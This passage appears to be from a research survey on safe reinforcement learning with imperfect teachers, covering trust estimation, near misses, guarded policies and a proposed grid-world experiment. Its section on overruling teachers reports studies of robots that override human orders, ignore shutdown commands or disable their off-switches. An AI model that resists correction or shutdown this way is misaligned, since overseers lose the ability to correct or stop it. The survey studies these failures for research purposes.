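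Kosoy's earlier post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, relaxes the conditions so that the teacher can become unreliable in some "corrupt" states, as long as it is sane elsewhere and does not lead the learner into them. Kosoy admits that this is "still unrealistic for humans in the real world", and that the method cannot model using AI to prevent catastrophes, because the teacher can already avoid them all.

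According to *New paper* (2019), a summary by MIRI, the research institute Kosoy was associated with, a later variant lets the learner mitigate catastrophes that the teacher could not handle alone. The teacher therefore needs less skill, but someone still has to establish that a particular teacher meets the remaining conditions.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that high-stakes applications should have a teacher who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether."

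Some learners may not need a teacher. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study a learner that can abstain, and prove that its regret grows more slowly than time if its inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. However, abstaining helps only where doing nothing is safe. For example, a surgical robot could safely abstain before an operation begins, but not in the middle of one.

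### A safe teacher by assumption

None of these learners estimates whether its teacher is safe. Kosoy's learner comes closest, because its hypotheses describe the teacher as well as the environment. But the teacher is sane in every hypothesis, so no evidence can lead the learner to conclude otherwise.

Suppose that in the Heaven or Hell example, left leads to Heaven but the teacher goes right, into Hell. Under hypothesis A, the teacher would never go right, and under hypothesis B, right leads to Heaven. Both assign zero probability to what happened, so Bayes' rule divides by zero. Kosoy notes that the algorithm may then do anything, but by that point the learner is already in Hell.

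Mentee also learns about its teacher, but only to predict what the teacher will do. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more, so an unfamiliar teacher gets more control than a familiar one, whether or not the unfamiliar teacher is safe. Ebtekar and Cohen's learner chooses among its teachers with fixed probabilities, so when its predicted value falls too low, any teacher may take over, including one whose earlier turns went badly.

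In both algorithms that ask in unfamiliar states, the learner follows and stores every answer to these questions. It can then take the same action in similar states without asking. One dangerous answer can therefore cause the same mistake many times, and the learner observes no rewards that might reveal the problem.

Asmar and Kochenderfer's learner weighs the expected benefit of an answer against the downside of asking, and it at least accounts for the possibility that its teacher is guessing. To estimate a teacher's safety in a similar way instead of assuming it, a learner would need evidence about the teacher that it could collect without making an irreversible mistake.

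## What is missing between trust models and safe reinforcement learning?

Methods for coping with traps assume that the teacher is safe. A trust model could in principle estimate how safe the teacher is, but it would have to rely on a record that rarely contains a disaster.

### A clean record proves little

Suppose a teacher has given 100 recommendations, all of them good. The beta model gives it a trust of 101/102, or 0.99, but this describes only the next recommendation. After n good recommendations, the same model puts the chance that the next m will all be good at

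(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

The probability that the next 100 recommendations are all good is 101/201, or about one half. This hardly matters if bad advice only wastes a few steps, but if bad advice is fatal, a learner with a trust of 0.99 has about a 50% chance of dying within 100 recommendations. It would need about 99,000 good recommendations before its chance of surviving the next 1,000 reached 99% under the model.

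The model is pessimistic partly because it starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely. But even without any starting belief, a learner needs many trials. If a teacher fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/1,000, this falls to 5% after about 3,000 trials, so a learner needs that many without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. It needs about 300,000 to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the level at which it has a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

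Forgetting old evidence makes this harder. Retaining the equivalent of 3,000 trials requires a forgetting factor of at least 0.9997, which would make the learner very slow to notice that a teacher had got worse.

Near misses offer a partial remedy because they are more common than disasters. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, measure them in simulated lane changes on a motorway. At speed v and distance d from another car, the cost is

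max(0, 1 − d / (1.2 v))

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 12 metres behind another, has a gap of 0.6 seconds. This is half the safe gap of 1.2 seconds, so the car incurs a cost of 0.5. If one near miss in 50 ends in a crash, a crash rate of 1 in 1,000 implies a near-miss rate of 1 in 20. 59 trials without a near miss are enough to rule out a near-miss rate that high with 95% confidence.

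However, the learner has to know the ratio of 50, and some dangers come without warning. For example, a bridge may carry a hundred cars and collapse under the next. Plaut and colleagues also expect a learner to detect close calls only in some cases.

A record also applies only to conditions like those where the learner collected it. Huang and colleagues' trained learner crashed in 1% to 2% of episodes in ordinary simulated traffic. When the surrounding cars followed paths recorded on a US highway, it crashed in 9%. The recorded cars could not react to the learner, which may explain part of the difference.

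### Testing a teacher means obeying it

The learner can usually collect those 3,000 trials only by following the teacher 3,000 times. If one recommendation in 1,000 is fatal, the learner has a 5% chance of surviving the test. For a 95% chance, it needs a teacher whose advice is fatal less than once in 58,000 recommendations.

Methods that avoid selective feedback add to the danger, because they are designed to send the agent back to teachers it doubts. *In Trust We Survive* (2026), on agents that learn to trust one another, goes further by multiplying an agent's exploration rate by 1.1 at each step while trust values vary widely, up to a maximum of 0.9. An agent that explores 10% of the time reaches the maximum in 24 steps, and needs about 440 steps with stable trust values to return to 10%. This is reasonable where mistakes do little harm, but an agent beside a cliff has reason to explore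 less when it doubts its partner.

Hearing advice is safer than following it. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, separate the two decisions. Their learner can ask a language model what to do in a small grid world:

1. It predicts the possible answers and works out what it would do after each.
2. It asks only if a cautious estimate of the benefit exceeds the price.
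3. It checks the recommended action against its own estimates, and follows the advice only if the action passes and looks at least as good as its own choice.

An action a passes the check if

L(a) ≥ max U(b) − ε

Here L and U are the lower and upper limits of the learner's estimate of an action's value, the maximum is taken over all actions b, and ε is a tolerance. Suppose the learner estimates the recommended action's value at between 5 and 8 and the alternative's at between 4 and 9. The check compares the lower limit of 5 with the highest upper limit, 9, so the recommended action passes only if the tolerance is at least 4. An uncertain learner therefore rejects good advice as well as bad.

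In tests, about 47% of corrupted answers and 65% of correct ones passed the check. If half of all answers are corrupted, 42% of those that pass are bad. At that corruption rate, switching off the check slightly raised the learner's score, because the check had blocked so much good advice. The limits L and U come from the learner's own experience, so they may not account for a disaster that has not yet happened.

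With the rule for asking, the learner asked far fewer questions. In one of the two main tasks, it scored 0.122 with 75 questions, against 0.093 without advice and 0.056 when it asked at every step, about 3,400 times. In the other task, advice did not help. A learner that asked the same number of questions early in training did about as well, and the version of the rule that the theory covers never triggered a question.

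A learner could also listen to a teacher it doubts while following one it trusts, and count how often they agree. This is safe, but the count can mislead, because two teachers can disagree when both are right or agree because both overlook the same hazard. Learning by watching someone perform the task is also safe. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, use recordings to learn Q-values that combine reward with an assessment of safety, although the learner never sees the safety rules or the cost of breaking them. But the method assumes that the recordings show safe behaviour, so someone must already have judged the demonstrator.

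### A mediocre teacher can be a good guard

The teacher in Huang and colleagues' experiments had been trained in a simpler environment that rewarded it only for moving. The table shows how it performed on the new task in medium traffic.

| Driver | Average reward | Share of episodes with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 30.4 | 0.01 |
| Learner before training | 16.3 | 0.75 |
| Learner after training | 47.3 | 0.01 |

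The teacher earned far less than the trained learner but crashed no more often. A learner that judged the teacher by average reward would dismiss it after scoring 31 on its own, when the learner might still be crashing often.

Separate trust values for reward and danger would prevent this. If 60 of a teacher's 100 recommendations improved on the learner's own choice and none led to a near miss, the beta model gives trust values of 0.60 for reward and 0.99 for avoiding danger. The learner can then choose its own route and let the teacher veto dangerous moves. If a teacher's advice earns high reward but is often dangerous, the learner could follow it only where mistakes are reversible.

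To combine the two values into one, the learner must set a penalty for crashing, measured in points. Suppose following teacher A earns 47 points per trip and leads to a crash on 5% of trips, while following teacher B earns 30 points and leads to a crash on 1%. A is better only if the penalty is less than 425 points. If the learner can't continue after a crash, the penalty is all the reward it would still have earned. It should therefore prefer B with 1,000 trips left, but A with only two.

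Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, use a teacher as a guard in this way. The teacher takes over when

V(s) − Q(s, learner's choice) > ε

V(s) is the value of leaving the teacher in control, and Q is the value of taking the learner's action first and then returning control to the teacher. In the paper's example, a slow car is blocking the road, and the learner wants to overtake it while the cautious teacher would stay behind. This rule lets the learner overtake if that is expected to turn out about as well as staying behind, whereas a guard that corrected every disagreement would never let it pass.

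When the values also count harm, with a weight of η, Xue and colleagues prove that the expected harm during training is at most

C + (1 − b) ε / (η (1 − γ)) + G / η

C is the harm the teacher would cause alone, and G is the extra reward that teacher and learner earn together. b, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how much of their disagreement the teacher settles by taking over. With b = 0.2, ε = 0.1, η = 10, γ = 0.99 and G = 20, the last two terms are 0.8 and 2. A heavier weight on harm shrinks both terms but does not change C. The bound guarantees little when the teacher is dangerous, although the abstract describes the safety guarantee as unaffected by the teacher's own performance.

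The method also needs estimates of V and Q before the learner starts. Xue and colleagues get them by letting the teacher act in the environment with random noise added to its actions. This would itself be dangerous if one wrong move could be fatal.

### Confidence where nothing has gone wrong

Suppose an action beside a cliff is fatal once in 200 attempts on average. A learner has a 61% chance of surviving 100 attempts. If it does, its Q-value for the action does not reflect the danger. Its estimates have settled, and a rule based on visit counts would make it ask for help only about 2% of the time. If a fall is as bad as 10,000 wasted steps, the Q-value leaves out an average penalty of 50 steps per attempt.

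Fading out the teacher as the learner gains experience removes protection in such states. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* still suggests this practice as a next step, with agents relying on stored advice at first and gradually more on their own policy. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) uses Island Navigation, a grid world with water to avoid, to compare learners that were told their distance from the nearest water with learners that were not. The comparison suggests that reward alone does not teach a learner to represent safety well.

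One response is for the learner to ask for help when the outcome is risky, even if the state is familiar. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel et al., 2026) measures unfamiliarity by the disagreement among several estimates, and risk by the spread among the worst outcomes the learner predicts for its intended action. A learner that has passed a blind junction many times may still predict a wide spread there. The learner asks for advice when either measure is high compared with its recent values. In simulated junctions, this raised the success rate by 5 to 7% over the same algorithm without advice.

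Both measures have gaps. The predicted outcomes may not include a disaster that has never happened. And because the comparison is with recent values, the learner treats a high level of risk as normal after a long dangerous stretch. Abouelazm and colleagues neither assume nor estimate how good the expert is.

Huang and colleagues connect the teacher's withdrawal to near misses instead of elapsed time. The teacher takes over for the rest of an episode once the cost exceeds a threshold τ. After each training period, the threshold changes:

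τ ← τ + κ (r* − r)

Here r is the recent share of steps under the teacher's control, r* is the target share, and κ sets the size of the change. With their settings of κ = 0.5 and r* = 0.05, a period without takeovers raises the threshold by 0.025. Twenty such periods raise it by 0.5, which is half the safe gap between cars. A higher threshold leads to fewer takeovers, so the rule can keep raising the threshold even if the learner drives no more safely. In their tests, however, the rule led to crashes in 1% of episodes, compared with 6% for a fixed setting. Each crash only ended an episode, so the learner could still correct a threshold that had risen too far.

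A guard can also keep the learner from finding out where the danger is. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020), a teacher moves the learner back to safety whenever it enters a trigger state. If the trigger states surround the dangerous ones, the teacher always rescues the learner before it reaches them. The method penalises the learner for each rescue so that its final policy does not depend on being rescued. The penalty gives the learner evidence of danger without a disaster, but someone has to know where to put the trigger states.

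Ebtekar and Cohen's pessimistic learner is cautious when it lacks experience. But it can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve a result that requires something none of its teachers has done.

### When the learner overrules its teacher

A learner that can reject advice needs its own idea of the goal, and mistakes in that idea affect how much it trusts the teacher. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that does not know what a person wants and infers it from the person's orders. The person follows the noisy-rational model, so orders are usually but not always right. At each step, the robot can obey or choose another action.

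A robot may do better by overruling an order because it can use all past orders to interpret the present one. Any one order may be a mistake, but mistakes tend to average out over many orders. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot expects at least as much reward as an obedient one at every step, and that the two behave identically only if the person never errs. The more often the person errs, the more the robot eventually gains by overruling, although it also takes longer to learn the goal. For example, they suggest that a car should let its owner take over in snow, but not let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

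The argument for obedience is that the robot's model may leave out something the person cares about. Suppose a car can drive at 30, 50 or 70 km/h and its model of the goal contains only speed, with an unknown weight. A positive weight makes 70 best and a negative weight makes 30 best, but no weight makes 50 uniquely best. The car therefore treats a teacher's recommendation of 50 as a mistake and overrules it, even when the teacher chose 50 because the road is icy.

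In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed too little and could do worse than blindly obedient robots. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than blindly obedient ones. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a test in which the robot obeys its first orders, ten in their experiment, and checks how many of them its model could have explained if each had been the first order it received. If the share is well below 100%, the model probably lacks a feature, and the robot stays obedient. This worked in their simulations, where the missing features affected every choice. But if a missing feature such as ice matters in only one state in 1,000, there is a 99% chance that none of the ten orders will involve it.

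*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a reply by Ryan Carey, points out that a programming error can also defeat the test. A robot may predict orders accurately, pass the test, and then act on a faulty model. It could then permanently ignore an order to shut down when shutting down is the better action.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, shows why a robot that is uncertain about its goal has reason to defer to a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. The table gives the robot's expected reward when a good action earns 10 points and switching off earns 0.

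| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Loss if it is bad | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 95% | 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| 95% | 1,000 | −40.5 | 9.5 | −2.4 |

Waiting for a perfect judge is always best, but if the judge is fallible, a confident robot does better to act at once. When the loss is 1,000, the robot does best to switch itself off. At a confidence of 99.99%, however, acting at once is again best, with an expected reward of 9.9 against 8.0 for waiting for the fallible judge. A learner can easily become that confident in a state where no disaster has yet occurred.

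Later work also finds that a robot's deference to people can easily fail. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person sometimes errs, the robot will leave its off-switch enabled only if it is uncertain. *The Veto Variable* (2026), citing the original paper, adds that a robot with another source of the same information may disable the switch and learn what it needs before deciding.

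Even bad advice can contain information, so a learner shouldn't discard it entirely. In *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) simulate a physician who sees a patient's mood and economic situation, and an automated agent that sees only a hormone level. The physician's decisions are worse than random, and the agent alone does no better than random, although it knows exactly how the simulated world works. An agent that also sees the physician's decision before making its own outperforms both, because the decision reveals something about the patient. The car could likewise treat the order to drive at 50 as a sign that its model is missing something, and slow down until it finds out what.

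### Learners that fail together

Suppose 100 learners each have a 1% chance of receiving fatal advice. If their teachers fail independently, the group loses one learner on average, and the chance of losing more than five is below 0.1%. If they all follow the same teacher in the same situation, the average loss is still one, but the chance of losing all 100 is 1%. A trust value based on averages is the same in both cases.

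Sharing records lets 100 learners collect 3,000 trials by following a teacher 30 times each. But a single false report can then mislead all of them, and a teacher that earns a high reputation and then gives bad advice harms the whole group at once. A shared estimate of the goal creates the same problem. If the estimate favors the wrong outcomes, every learner that uses it to rate experts, as in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, will trust the same bad teachers.

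Shihab and colleagues warn that repeated calls to a language model with one prompt tend to reproduce a single error, so several answers from one model can look like independent opinions when they are not. A majority of five independent teachers, each right 80% of the time, is right 94% of the time. If all five answers come from the same model and repeat the same error, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

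A group can limit the damage by letting one learner try a new kind of recommendation while the others wait. If the advice is fatal, the group loses one learner instead of 100. This slows the group down, and it works only if the harm appears soon enough for the others to notice.

### How much work combines the two?

Almost no methods from 2025 or 2026 learn how much to trust a teacher under a safety constraint. The closest ones each solve part of the problem.

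| Work | Treatment of the teacher | Treatment of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Uses one fixed teacher as a low-risk guide | Limits expected cost; teacher takes over after near misses |
| Abouelazm and colleagues | Makes no estimate of its quality | Asks for advice where outcomes look risky |
| Shihab and colleagues | Checks each answer against the learner's own estimates | Has no separate measure of danger |
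| Papadopoulos and Vouros | Assumes safe demonstrations | Infers unknown safety limits |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Assumes safe teachers | Treats anything new as potentially very bad |
| *In Trust We Survive* | Learns trust in other agents | Uses perceived risk to adjust exploration |

None of them estimates from evidence how dangerous a teacher is and then limits that teacher's influence accordingly.

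### An experiment

Researchers could test a combined method in a version of Island Navigation where a learner that enters the water can never leave. It would have four teachers:

- a slow teacher that the researchers have verified as safe
- a fast teacher that is also safe
- a fast teacher that occasionally recommends a step into the water
- a teacher that gives good advice until the learner relies on it, then lies beside the water

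The learner would know only which teacher the researchers had verified. For each of the others, it would keep separate records of reward and danger, grouped by distance from the water. Because it can see that distance, it could count advice to move needlessly close to the water as a near miss without following it. It would follow an unverified teacher only within a fixed risk budget, and otherwise follow the verified one.

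Suppose the learner's chance of disaster over its life must stay within 1%. After 3,000 recommendations without a disaster, the upper limit on a teacher's failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, so the learner can follow only ten more. If those 3,000 recommendations also produced no near misses, and one near miss in 50 leads to disaster, the upper limit falls to 1 in 50,000 and the learner can follow 500 more. The researchers should also test a version in which the water is invisible until the learner enters it, because the near-miss count would be useless there.

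The comparison should include learners that use a single trust value, learners that follow only the verified teacher, and learners whose teachers fade out on a schedule. Some groups should share their records and others should keep them separate, so that researchers can compare both the average number of learners lost and the largest number lost at once.

Such an experiment needs far more runs than is usual in this field. If none of 20 learners enters the water, the true rate of entering it could still be as high as 14%. Reliably distinguishing a 1% disaster rate from a 2% rate would take about 2,300 independent runs of each method. The combined method would be worth its extra complexity if it lost fewer learners than a single trust value while earning the same reward, and earned more reward than following the verified teacher alone.
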